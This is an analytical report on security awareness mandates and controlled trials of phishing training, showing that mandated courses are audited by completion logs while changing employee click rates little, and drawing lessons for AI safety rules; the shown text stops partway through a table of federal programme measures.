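# What Security Awareness Mandates Teach About AI Safety Requirements

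## What security awareness rules require and how compliance is shown

Security awareness mandates require organisations to teach their staff about threats to computers and data. Legislatures, regulators, industry bodies and insurers impose them on hospitals, shops that take card payments, government agencies and many other organisations. Under most mandates, the organisation must carry out an activity that should make it safer, and someone checks that it did. Several rules on artificial intelligence now follow a similar design. Large field experiments have found that security training changes behaviour little, so its history may be a warning to people who write AI rules. Whether the comparison holds depends first on what the security rules require.

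### Phishing and the training against it

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a harmful link, open a harmful file or reveal a password. The lure is the story a message tells, such as a change in holiday policy. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues cite a 2023 IBM study that ranked phishing as the largest single source of successful breaches, at 16%. After two decades of research, mail filters still miss some of these messages, so organisations also try to prepare the people who receive them.

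The older method is the annual awareness course, in which employees watch online videos on passwords, phishing and other threats and answer quiz questions. Many organisations also test their staff with simulated phishing messages. The share of recipients who click the link is the failure rate. An employee who clicks immediately sees a page that reveals the test and explains how to recognise such messages. This is called embedded training. Employees who do not click see no lesson that month. Ho and colleagues describe a multi-billion-dollar industry that sells these exercises as a service, and they note that the US health department recommends both annual courses and monthly simulations to all medium and large healthcare organisations.

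### What the mandates require

In US health care, the duty comes from the Security Rule, which protects electronic patient data under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires hospitals, health insurers and their contractors to implement "a security awareness and training program for all members of its workforce", including managers. The programme covers periodic reminders and procedures on malicious software, log-in monitoring and passwords. All four items are "addressable", meaning that an organisation may substitute an equivalent measure if it documents why the original does not suit it. The rule requires organisations to run a programme, but it does not set how often training must take place, mention phishing or specify a result that the training must produce.

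A stricter version has been pending since January 2025. *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposal from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), would require every worker to take training at least once every 12 months, and new workers to take it within 30 days of gaining access to the systems. Organisations would have to document that they had provided the training. HHS said it proposed the change because organisations were failing to train people properly, and cited an ambulance company that had possibly trained nobody. A firmer duty to train is a sensible answer to that problem, but it does less for an organisation that trains everyone and sees no change. The proposal goes a little further in its suggestions for testing safeguards. The National Law Review reports that these include knowledge tests after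 training and reviews of system logs to see whether staff follow the policies.

These proposed changes are not yet binding. *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reported that HHS had moved its target date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action. In November 2026 the EHR Association was still debating the proposal's wording in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026). HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms that the existing rule stays in effect during the rulemaking.

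Businesses that handle payment cards must follow a private standard that card companies and banks enforce by contract. Requirement 12.6 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, is much more specific than HIPAA. Staff must receive training "upon hire and at least once every 12 months", through more than one method of communication. Once a year they must also acknowledge that they have read and understood the security policy, so the standard requires a record as well as training. Since 31 March 2025 the training has had to cover phishing and social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access or information. The standard requires technical defences against phishing separately, and neither replaces the other, so a company whose filters caught every phishing message would still have to train its staff. The standard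 describes periodic tests of how many employees report phishing as good practice but does not require them.

Federal agencies in the United States have had to provide security training since the 1980s. One purpose of the training under U.S. Congress' *P.L. 100–235* (1988) was "to encourage the use of improved computer security practices", which concerns employees' behavior. The current law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), has a narrower aim. As codified in the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, it requires "security awareness training to inform personnel" of the risks in their work and their duties under agency policy. A regulation still in force in August 2026, the eCFR's *Information systems security awareness training program*, provides that all users of federal systems "must be exposed to security awareness materials at least annually", a condition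 an agency can meet even if no one learns anything.

FISMA does require a test of results, but of the security programme as a whole rather than of training alone. Each agency must evaluate the effectiveness of its security policies and practices at least once a year, and an independent evaluator, often the agency's inspector general, must assess the effectiveness of the whole programme. The statute does not say what counts as effective training.

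The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, applies through national laws to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Article 21 requires them to manage their cyber risks with measures that include "basic cyber hygiene practices and cybersecurity training" and policies for assessing whether the measures work. Article 20 makes training compulsory for members of management bodies, but member states need only encourage it for other employees. NIS2 therefore requires organisations to assess how well their measures work, but does not set a level of effectiveness they must reach.

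Insurers apply pressure through the questionnaire about safeguards that a company typically answers when it applies for cover against cyber losses. Each insurer writes its own form, but staff training is a common item, and the usual question is whether the company trains its staff, which is a question about an activity. Ho and colleagues observe that organisations train partly "to satisfy regulations or insurance guidelines". The training vendor Hook Security, in *PCI DSS*, advertises that the records its customers keep for the card standard will also answer an insurer's questionnaire. This sales page is weak evidence of what underwriters want, but better evidence that vendors expect their customers to need records.

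### From statute to completion log

The federal duty is the easiest to trace from statute to detailed requirements because the government publishes the rules at each level. Under FISMA, agencies must use a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as their baseline. Control AT-2 turns the statutory phrase into an instruction, with some details left to the organisation. The May 2026 version, reproduced in FedRAMP's *Awareness and Training (AT)*, requires an organisation to "provide security and privacy literacy training to system users" when they start and then at an interval the organisation chooses. Control AT-4 requires the organisation to document and monitor its training and to keep a record for each individual for a period it also chooses.

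One of the catalogue's optional additions, AT-2(1), consists of practical exercises that simulate real incidents. Of all the training controls, it comes closest to observing how people behave. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for government use, has several baselines, which are sets of controls that cloud providers must meet. All of them include the control on training records, but none includes AT-2(1).

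The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Awareness and Training (AT) Standard* (2025) fills in the blanks for that agency, requiring training once each fiscal year and individual records to be kept for at least three years. The Department went beyond the minimum by adopting the practical exercises, which may include simulated spear phishing (phishing tailored to its recipient). Users who miss the due date for the course lose their network access until they finish it. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for staff in the exercises.

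The course is often a commercial product. At UCSD Health, the Californian hospital system where Ho and colleagues ran their experiment, employees take a yearly course with material from the vendor KnowBe4, and another vendor, Proofpoint, supplies the simulated phishing. The personnel system automatically assigns the course to new staff and again 365 days after they complete it.

The duty to train employees can limit research into the training. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied more than 12,000 employees of a financial technology firm. They had to keep the untrained comparison group small because the firm needed most of its employees to take the annual course "for compliance purposes". The untrained employees took it after the study ended.

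In the last stage, auditors check compliance. Under HIPAA, HHS auditors follow a published protocol. They obtain the training policy, the course materials and, for topics such as malicious software, records of which workers should have received training and which did. They also judge from documents whether the programme is "reasonable and appropriate" for people's jobs. An assessor under the card standard similarly examines attendance records, course content and signed acknowledgements, but also interviews staff to confirm that they completed the training and know their role in protecting card data. According to Hook Security, most training programmes that fail an assessment fail because individual employees miss their annual training deadline.

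### Five steps from duty to protection

A safety requirement of this kind protects people only if the duty leads to an activity, the activity is documented and changes behaviour, and the changed behaviour reduces harm.

| Step | In security training | What an auditor could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Duty | A law, standard, contract or insurer requires training | The organisation's written policy |
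| 2. Activity | Staff take the course | Course materials, interviews |
| 3. Evidence of the activity | The system logs each completion | Attendance records, acknowledgements |
| 4. Changed behaviour | Staff click less often and report more | Results of simulated phishing, reports of real messages |
| 5. Less harm | Fewer or smaller breaches | Incident and loss records |

The third step, evidence, allows compliance to be checked, and auditors normally look no further. A completion log does not change anyone's behaviour, so any effect the training has comes from the activity itself. Staff interviews go slightly further, since an employee who can explain the policy has at least retained something. The knowledge tests that HHS has suggested would do the same. Neither shows how that employee would handle a convincing phishing message when busy.

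Auditors have fair reasons to stop at the log. It is easy to inspect, two auditors will read it the same way, and it exposes an organisation that trained nobody. Behaviour is harder to judge. Clicks in simulated phishing are only a proxy for harm, and their number depends heavily on the lure the organisation picks. Breaches are also hard to use as a measure, because they have many causes and a single organisation may go years without a serious one. Still, an auditor who stops at the third step has to assume that the activity leads to safer behaviour and that safer behaviour leads to less harm. If either assumption is wrong, an organisation can get a perfect audit result without being protected.

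### Three types of rule

Rules differ in where along the chain they place the duty. A means-based rule prescribes an action. For example, the card standard requires a yearly course. The Council chose that remedy, and a company complies by applying it, whether or not it works.

A management-based rule requires an organisation to write and follow its own plan for a risk. HIPAA has such a rule alongside its training requirement. Organisations must analyse the risks to their patient data and adopt measures "sufficient to reduce risks and vulnerabilities to a reasonable and appropriate level". A hospital could conclude from its analysis that log-in hardware would protect it better than more training and buy the hardware, but it would still have to provide the required training. HHS auditors review the plan and judge whether the measures fit the risks it identifies. This takes more skill than reading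 a log, and much of the evidence is again paperwork.

An outcome-based rule sets a result and leaves the method open. Security law has few pure examples. HHS came close in its 2025 proposal, which would require organisations to have written procedures for restoring critical systems and data within 72 hours of losing them, and to test their contingency plans every year. Restoration time matters to patients, but the proposal as drafted requires the procedures, not the restoration itself. A purely outcome-based rule would put a hospital in breach if its critical systems were still down after 72 hours, even if it had written and tested its procedures.

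One text can also combine the types. PCI DSS lets a company replace many of the prescribed controls with its own if it meets a stated objective. For the yearly course, the objective is that personnel "remain knowledgeable about the threat landscape", know their responsibilities and can get help when they need it. This is a result, but it concerns what employees know, and the company could achieve it without reducing the number who click on phishing links.

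Three kinds of AI rule raise the same question of what they require and how much of it is checked. Rules on staff training, which the EU's AI Act covers under "AI literacy", aim to give people the skills and knowledge to use AI systems in an informed way. Red-teaming rules call for testers to try to make a system fail or cause harm. Rules on documentation and audits require developers to record how they built and tested a system, and often have someone else check.

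## What phishing training does in controlled studies

An auditor who accepts a completion log assumes that the training it records changes how people behave. Researchers can test this by sending simulated phishing to trained and untrained staff over the same period and comparing their failure rates. Tracking a single workforce over time is not enough, because failure rates can fall when later messages are easier to spot, even if nobody has learned anything. A randomised controlled trial assigns staff at random to training or to an untrained control group. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the training.

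Most early studies of phishing training took place in laboratories, where volunteers usually got better at spotting deceptive messages. Trials with employees doing their normal work have been far less encouraging.

### The UC San Diego Health trial

The most detailed evidence comes from Ho and colleagues' analysis of a hospital system's records, which cover 19,789 employees, from nurses to finance staff, over eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023. In each round, every employee received one message from a set of ten, which included a password reset, a shared document, a traffic ticket and a new vacation policy.

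The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950 and kept them in those groups throughout. People in the control group who clicked saw an error page that did not mention phishing. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw a lesson, which was a static page of advice for two groups and an interactive exercise with questions for the other two. In each pair, one group's lesson was generic and the other's dealt with the message the employee had just clicked. Each of the ten messages went to members of all five groups, so differences between lures could not be mistaken for effects of training.

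The annual course was harder to test because hospital policy requires everyone to take it, so Ho and colleagues compared employees by how long ago they had finished it. Earlier studies had found that gains on security quizzes disappear within one to five months, so if the course protected people, those who had just taken it should have clicked less than those who took it most of a year before.

Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the time since an employee had finished the course and the odds of clicking. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a person with a 20% chance of clicking has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one situation by the odds in another, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. For every 30 days since an employee had finished the course, the odds ratio for clicking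 was 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.996 to 1.000. If the course had a benefit that wore off, the ratio would be above 1. About 16% of employees were overdue for the course in an average month, and they clicked about as often as people who had finished it within the past 30 days.

This method can detect a benefit only if it fades. A lasting benefit from the first course would also produce a flat failure rate, and the hospital had no group of never-trained employees for comparison. The finding is therefore strong evidence against repeating the course every year, as many mandates require, but weaker evidence against giving it once.

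The lessons after a click did reduce later failures. The odds ratio for failing a later test was 0.905 in the training groups compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). For a person with a 20% chance of clicking, that would lower the chance to about 18.5%. Averaged over the ten messages, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups. If an organisation sent 10,000 such messages, untrained staff would click on about 1,375 of them and trained staff on about 1,205, any one of which might be enough for an attacker.

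UC San Diego's own account of the study, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes this 1.7-point fall as a 2% reduction in the likelihood of clicking. That slightly understates the effect of the training. The starting rate was almost 14%, so the fall removed about an eighth of the clicks.

The benefit also varied by lure. In the control group, 3.4% of employees fell for a fake alert about a login account, compared with about 1% in the trained groups. The most successful lure, a fake vacation policy, fooled 31% of the control group and 30% to 32% of the trained groups, so training made no clear difference there. The share of all employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth.

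### Few people read the lesson

The effect was small partly because only about 10% of recipients in a typical test clicked and so saw the lesson. Many people in the training groups went months without any training. The 1.7-point figure therefore measures the effect of the whole programme as the hospital ran it, and is only weak evidence of how a lesson affects someone who reads it.

Most of the lessons went largely unread. Staff in the four training groups failed 15,332 tests, and each failure opened a lesson. Depending on the format, 37% to 51% of these sessions lasted zero seconds because the employee closed the page at once, though browser tools that block scripts may account for some of the zeros. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and more than three quarters within a minute. Staff completed 24% of the sessions. By contrast, volunteers in one of the laboratory studies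 that had supported training spent 15 minutes on the material.

Ho and colleagues checked whether employees had grown tired of the lessons and found that they had not. Employees completed 23% of the lessons they saw for the first time and 24% of the repeats. A likelier explanation is that people at work treat security as secondary to whatever they are doing when the message arrives.

In the most hopeful result, the minority of employees who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than colleagues who received the same kind of exercise but didn't finish one (odds ratio 0.809, 95% confidence interval 0.730 to 0.896). This doesn't show that requiring everyone to finish would help, because the hospital randomly assigned the lessons but employees chose whether to complete them. Conscientious people may be more likely both to finish an exercise and to check links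 carefully, in which case the finishers would have done better even if the exercise had taught them nothing.

Ho and colleagues reply that if conscientiousness explained the whole difference, people who finished the static lesson should also have done better than those who did not, but they showed no improvement (odds ratio 1.059, not significant). This is some evidence against that explanation, but people who finished the static lesson may differ from those who finished the interactive one. To complete the static lesson, an employee only had to press a button at the bottom of a page, whereas the interactive exercise required an answer to every question. Staff completed 33% of the generic static lessons and 16% of the generic interactive ones, although the rates for the tailored versions were almost equal. Ho and colleagues leave the question open.

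The same doubt applies to the finding that each additional static lesson an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing a later test. Only employees who keep failing tests can complete several lessons, so the association may again reflect who they are rather than any effect of the lessons. The statistical model adjusts for earlier failures, but it cannot capture everything that makes a person easy to deceive.

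### Other trials with an untrained group

Caputo, Pfleeger, Freeman and Johnson published an earlier experiment in 2014 as *Going Spear Phishing*. According to Ho and colleagues, Caputo's team randomly assigned employees to a static lesson or a control group, sent them three rounds of simulated phishing and found no significant difference in failure rates. Rozema and Davis put the sample at 1,359 people, probably too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the San Diego study.

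A much larger trial found that the lesson did slight harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months the company sent each employee eight simulated phishing messages. Half the employees, chosen at random, saw a training page if they fell for a message completely, for example by entering a password, and the other half did not.

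The half with training clicked 3,593 times and the half without it 3,087 times. Each half received about 59,000 messages, so the failure rates were roughly 6.1% and 5.2%, a difference of about 86 clicks per 10,000 messages. The half with training also had more people who clicked more than once, 801 compared with 647. These people matter most here because only they could have seen the page and then clicked again.

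Lain and colleagues suspected that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just stopped a real attack. The evidence is thin, since only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it. Employees also didn't have to read the page, and Lain and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of voluntary training.

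San Diego's small benefit and this small harm are both within two percentage points of zero. The programmes also differed in length, lures and lessons, and any of these differences could explain a gap this small.

Another trial, by some of the same researchers, helps explain where a small benefit might come from. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) worked with a large company in Switzerland that sent three simulated phishing messages to 4,554 employees over about six weeks. They randomly divided the employees into nine groups. One group saw a training page as soon as they entered their login details on the fake site. Another got no training but received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group heard nothing, not even that they had failed a test.

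Lain and colleagues then looked at the employees who had failed once and still had a chance to fail again. In the control group, 7.9% failed all three tests, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the lesson and 1.5% of those who received the warning. Each group had only 127 to 151 people by this stage, so these percentages represent about ten, one and two employees. When only clicks were counted, the lesson made no significant difference compared with doing nothing, but people who received the warning clicked significantly less than either of the other groups.

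Lain and colleagues conclude that training works by reminding people of the danger of phishing and that its content adds little. The San Diego figures fit this well, since someone who closes a page after a few seconds can be reminded of the danger but can hardly learn much. Besides reminding people, the warning email contained a threat and informed the manager, and the trial cannot show which part mattered. Still, an email with no instruction in it did at least as well as a professionally designed lesson. Neither compulsory training for people who had failed twice nor a reward for reporting phishing (a box of chocolates) brought a significant improvement.

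All these trials tested lessons that follow a click. Rozema and Davis tested the kind of course employees must take whether or not they click, which is closer to what mandates require. At the financial technology firm they studied, 6,023 employees watched lectures and took a quiz, 6,026 watched the same lectures and then did interactive exercises, and 462 received no training until the study ended. Within three months of the training, everyone received one simulated phishing message.

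The failure rate was 10.6% after the lectures, 10.4% after the lectures and exercises, and 9.8% among the untrained. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.450). Training also did not significantly change the share of people who reported the message, which was 9.7% among trained employees and 8.9% among the untrained.

These figures also make self-selection the more likely explanation for why employees in San Diego who finished their interactive exercises then clicked less. At the firm, employees were assigned exercises at random and the company checked that they completed them, but they did no better than colleagues who had only watched the lectures. The comparison is not conclusive, because the firm's exercises were different and employees did them in advance instead of straight after a mistake.

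One of Rozema and Davis's results could favour training. Trained employees seemed to do relatively better on the hardest lures and worse on the easy ones, with a shift of more than nine percentage points between the two. Rozema and Davis treat this as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The pattern is worth testing again, preferably with a larger control group than the study's 462 people, who were spread over three levels of difficulty.

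### People who click repeatedly

In 2019, Gordon and colleagues studied employees at a US healthcare system who repeatedly clicked on simulated phishing emails. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, employees who had failed at least five simulations in two years had to take an intensive course, but they still failed more often than their colleagues over the next five simulations. The course may still have lowered their own failure rate, but showing that would require a comparison with similar employees who had not taken it.

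*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examines why some people click repeatedly. It analyses 192,840 simulated phishing messages that a large research university sent to 19,341 staff in 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. Clicking and seeing the education page may change what a person does next, or some people may always be more likely to click because of their job, workload or computer skills.

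In a simple model, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by 11.6 percentage points. When Hydari and colleagues adjusted for stable differences between people, the effect fell to 1.4 points. Their preferred model, which also adjusts for how past behaviour determines who sees the education page, gave 7.1 points. They treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as the lower and upper limits of the true effect.

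They conclude from this that most repeat clicking reflects stable differences between employees, which may explain 85% to 90% of the apparent effect. That range relies on the lower limit. At the upper limit, the adjustments remove only about 40% of the effect, so "most" is plausible but not certain.

The university showed the education page to everyone who clicked, so there was no untrained control group, and Hydari and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the click from the effect of the page. Still, both of their estimates are above zero, which means that, on average, clicking and then seeing the page did not make the next click less likely.

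The extra risk of clicking next time almost disappeared when the page either appealed to emotion or offered a rule of thumb, and also urged people to report suspicious messages. This is worth testing in a future trial, but it is not yet proof, because each campaign had its own message and page, and something else about those campaigns could have made the difference.

### Studies that favour training

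The most favourable recent study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), followed more than 1,300 employees throughout 2024 at 20 companies under a single European owner. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing message had to complete a short course before returning to normal work, a requirement that Lain and colleagues had not tested in their 15-month trial. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year, and Tóth and colleagues credit the training with halving the risk.

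The study had no untrained control group because the programme covered everyone. Tóth and colleagues compared the result with an industry average of 4.1% published by the vendor KnowBe4, but that figure also comes from companies that train their staff. The study also used 31 different lures, with failure rates from 0% to 36%, and the mix changed from month to month. Harder lures in January than in the autumn could have produced much of the decline, and the study's design makes it impossible to separate that effect from any effect of training.

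Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one message never fell for another, and they attribute this to the feedback and training. The 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues suggests that this usually happens without training too. In that trial, 69% of those who clicked did so only once, and the untrained half had fewer repeat clickers than the trained half.

In their data, newcomers made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but about 25% of the failures. Training may have protected longer-serving employees, but newcomers also do not yet know what an ordinary message from their employer looks like, and that alone could make them easier to deceive.

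Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023), in *Evaluating organizational phishing awareness training on an enterprise scale*, sent three simulated phishing messages to about 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution. The timing of training before a message made no significant difference to the failure rate. They nevertheless recommend training and conclude that giving it beforehand can improve an organisation's awareness. They describe the study as a controlled experiment, but Ho and colleagues point out that it had no true control group and that failures might have declined over time because the lures were weaker.

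A large sample does not make up for the lack of a randomly chosen control group. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* (2019) drew on more than 2.9 million simulated emails at six hospitals and found that employees had lower odds of clicking after repeated campaigns, but it had no such group, so the result is an association. Siadati and colleagues (2017) also found a benefit, in a company with 19,000 employees. Ho and colleagues explain that this second study was not a randomised controlled trial, so Siadati's team had to estimate the effect of training with a statistical model.

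Only one study in this group measures security incidents instead of clicks, and incidents are much closer to the harm that mandates aim to prevent. Kweon and colleagues (2021) examined 7,089 organisations in Korea and, according to Ho and colleagues' summary, found that those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. But organisations that invest more in training probably also invest more in filters, software updates and specialist staff, any of which could explain the correlation.

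| Study | Setting | Untrained control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caputo and colleagues | 1,359 employees | Yes, randomised | No significant effect |
| Lain and colleagues, 15-month trial | 14,733 employees | Yes, randomised | More clicks with training |
| Lain and colleagues, six-week trial | 4,554 employees | Yes, randomised | Fewer repeated failures; a warning did as well as a lesson |
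| Ho and colleagues, lessons after a click | 19,789 employees | Yes, randomised | 1.7 points fewer failures |
| Ho and colleagues, annual course | Same employees | No | No link with time since the course |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 employees | Yes, but only 462 people | No significant effect |
| Gordon and colleagues | Repeat clickers at a US healthcare system | No | Still failed more than colleagues |
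| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 university staff | No | A click and a lesson did not reduce the next click |
| Tóth and colleagues | Over 1,300 employees | No | Failure rate halved |
| Hillman and colleagues | About 5,000 employees | No | Timing of training made no difference |
| Kweon and colleagues | 7,089 organisations | No | More training, fewer incidents |

The claims of a large benefit all come from studies without an untrained control group. Studies with one found effects ranging from slight harm to modest improvement. Without a control group, a large improvement could have causes other than the training, though the studies of repeat clickers show that omitting one does not always make training look better than it is.

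Specialists still disagree about what to make of this record. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026), a debate among three experts from universities and industry, calls the value of simulation training "hotly-debated". Even so, its topics included why many programmes fail to change behaviour and the need for meaningful measures of whether they work. The debate adds no new trial, and is notable mainly because Dawkins and Haney work at NIST, the agency whose catalogue of controls requires federal bodies to train their staff.

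### How the duty to train weakens the evidence

Good control groups are scarce partly because of the mandates. To find out whether a course works, an employer has to withhold it from some people for a while, which is hard to do when everyone must take it every year. In San Diego, the requirement meant there was no untrained group for the annual course, so Ho and colleagues could not tell whether the course was useless or had a lasting benefit.

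At the financial technology firm, Rozema and Davis could postpone the course for only 462 people, while more than 12,000 took it. A small control group makes the estimate imprecise, however large the other groups are. A rough calculation from their published rates puts the 95% confidence interval for training's effect on the click rate between a drop of about 2 percentage points and a rise of about 3.5. That range includes a benefit as large as the 1.7 points found in San Diego. If the firm had divided the same employees equally among the three groups, the margin of error would have shrunk from about 2.8 points to about 1.1, and the study would probably have detected a benefit of that size.

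The study is therefore good evidence that the course had no large effect, but it would have missed a modest benefit. This limitation should trouble supporters of training as much as critics.

Mandates affect the other trials less directly. The control group in San Diego still had to take the annual course, and the Swiss company trained its staff on arrival and gave them a refresher every year. The employees counted as untrained had missed only the lesson shown after a click. The trials therefore measured what that lesson adds to general training, and its effect on people with no training could be larger.

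Employers are freer to experiment with lessons given to employees who click a simulated phishing link, because the main rules seldom require such lessons. The best evidence is therefore about mostly optional training, while the annual course that many organisations must provide has been tested much less rigorously.

### What the trials did not test

Training could help an organisation even if it did not reduce clicks, by getting employees to report phishing messages sooner. If one employee reports a message quickly, the security team can remove it from other inboxes before more people open it. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting speed, because hospital staff could report messages through several channels. Rozema and Davis checked whether the first report of a message came before the first click. It did for 67% of the messages in the control group, 75% in the lecture group and 29% in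 the group with lectures and exercises, but only 17 messages had received both clicks and reports, too few to support a conclusion.

None of the large trials tested live teaching either. Ho and colleagues accept that an instructor who explained each person's mistakes might achieve much more than a web page. Live teaching would also cost much more, and an employer with 20,000 staff would need to know that it worked before paying for it. No large randomised trial has tested the effect of making staff complete an interactive lesson straight after they click a phishing link.

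The trials did not measure the effects of the rest of the annual course. An employee who still clicks on links may have learned to choose better passwords. The randomised trials counted clicks, reports and, in some cases, passwords entered on a fake site. They did not measure breaches, so whether safer behaviour reduces harm remains untested.

Finally, most of the simulated messages imitated ordinary mass phishing. The 15-month trial deliberately left out messages tailored to individuals, and the San Diego hospital and the financial technology firm used templates from their vendors. Rozema and Davis warn that generative AI can now produce convincing messages in bulk, without the poor grammar that used to expose many phishing messages. Courses that teach people to look for such flaws may work less well against these messages than they did in the trials.

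## How a required activity outlives the evidence for it

Training mandates have become stricter while the evidence for training has weakened. The card standard made phishing a compulsory training topic in 2025, and HHS proposed a strict yearly training requirement for health care, although the randomised trials published by then had found modest benefits at best. This can happen without anyone being foolish or dishonest, because auditors, vendors, insurers and managers all have reasons to keep the training going whether or not it works.

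### From precaution to ritual

Ritual compliance means carrying out and recording a required activity whether or not it reduces the risk. Such an activity can start as a sensible precaution. People who have never heard of phishing cannot look out for it, so it is reasonable to try teaching them about it.

Organizations can end up continuing a precaution whether or not it works. Early studies suggest that it helps, and a standard makes it compulsory. Auditors need something they can check, so they ask for records. Vendors then sell a product that supplies both the activity and the records. By then, a manager who drops the activity risks being blamed for the next breach.

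Phishing training fits this account, except that the requirement came before the evidence. In the 1980s, before phishing had a name, Congress required federal agencies to give their staff security training. Favourable laboratory studies later appeared to support this requirement. The mandates never depended on a particular finding, which may be one reason later trials have not weakened them.

### Training as ceremony

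Sociologists had a theory of such activities long before phishing. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations have so many departments, policies and procedures with little connection to their daily work. They argued that organisations adopt these structures partly because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as the proper way to do things, and not only because they make complex work efficient, which was the usual explanation. They called these shared beliefs myths, meaning that people take the value of a practice for granted without checking its results, even though the belief may be true.

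An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, so outsiders trust and continue to support it. If it does not conform, it can be accused of negligence. Meyer and Rowan give the example of No Smoking signs, which a firm needs for its own protection even if nobody enforces them. An annual security course can protect an employer in the same way.

When an organisation conforms to an accepted practice that does not suit its work, close inspection would expose the mismatch. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations deal with this by decoupling, or letting a gap open between their formal structure and what they actually do. They keep inspection light and count activities instead of results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they write, and schools produce students rather than learning. A security team that reports how many employees it has trained is also counting an activity. Outside bodies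 often cooperate by accepting credentials and categories at face value, as when an auditor checks only the completion log.

Meyer and Rowan expected this mainly where results are hard to judge. A buyer can inspect a car and reject it, but it is much harder to show that a school failed to educate a particular graduate. Security training is more like schooling, because breaches are a poor guide to how well a course worked.

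The theory fits phishing training imperfectly. It predicts that organisations will avoid evaluation, yet many employers track clicks, and several let researchers run randomised trials and publish unflattering results. The survival of a weak programme is also poor evidence for the theory, since an effective programme would survive too. Meyer and Rowan also thought ceremony could be useful, because it could commit people to acting in good faith, and those who believed in a programme might work hard to make it succeed.

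### Two kinds of decoupling

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two failures that are both called "decoupling". Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between what an organisation's policy requires and what its people do. Means–ends decoupling is a gap between what people do and the result it is supposed to produce. Bromley and Powell argue that researchers had concentrated on policy–practice decoupling and overlooked means–ends decoupling, which they consider more common and more consequential today.

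The ambulance company that may have trained nobody is an example of policy–practice decoupling. The trials mostly show means–ends decoupling, because employees took the annual courses but clicked on phishing links about as often as colleagues who had not taken one recently or at all.

The San Diego hospital system delivered its embedded training as planned, and the lessons had a small benefit even though many employees closed them without reading them. The activity was therefore still linked to its result, but only weakly, so decoupling is better understood as a matter of degree.

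Stricter enforcement can close the gap between policy and practice, but not the gap between practice and results, which it may even widen. Wijen (2014), writing about sustainability standards, argues that rigid rules can secure compliance while leaving people too little freedom to deal with complex local causes. The argument is theoretical and comes from another field, but the risk is real for rules that specify a course's format and frequency. A security team that must deliver the same course to everyone has less time to try something else.

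Bromley and Powell expect means–ends decoupling to make organisations more complex, keep them in a state of constant reform and divert resources from their main goals. Security training is at least a plausible example of constant reform. When static training pages prove weak, an employer can try interactive or tailored pages, or new videos, without asking whether any course would do much.

*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) gives more direct evidence that organisations use the same practice very differently. The researchers interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly selected nonprofit organisations around San Francisco, of which 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some leaders had adopted planning because a funder required it and others because they wanted to manage better, and the documents they called plans varied enormously. Some organisations never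 put their plans into practice, while others planned routinely without much connection to their main purpose. The paper also cites research on stock exchanges which found that decoupling was more likely when the practice had spread through coercion. Mandates in general may carry the same risk, although a country opening a stock exchange is very different from an employer buying a course.

### What federal programmes count as success

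NIST researchers Haney, Jacobs and colleagues asked people who run security training how they judge it. For *Approaches and Challenges of Federal Cybersecurity Awareness Programs* (2022), they held eight focus groups with US federal employees who ran or oversaw awareness programmes, then surveyed 96 employees with such duties. Not everyone answered every question.

Completion rates were the most common measure of effectiveness, used by 84% of the 79 people who answered that question. Most programmes used at least five measures, and 72% counted clicks in simulated phishing. Only 41% looked at trends in security incidents, which are closer to the harm that training is meant to prevent.

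| Measure of effectiveness | Share of programmes using it |
|---|---|
| Training completion rates | 84% |
| Clicks in simulated phishing | 72% |
| Audit reports and evaluations | 67% |
| Reports of simulated phishing by employees | 62% |
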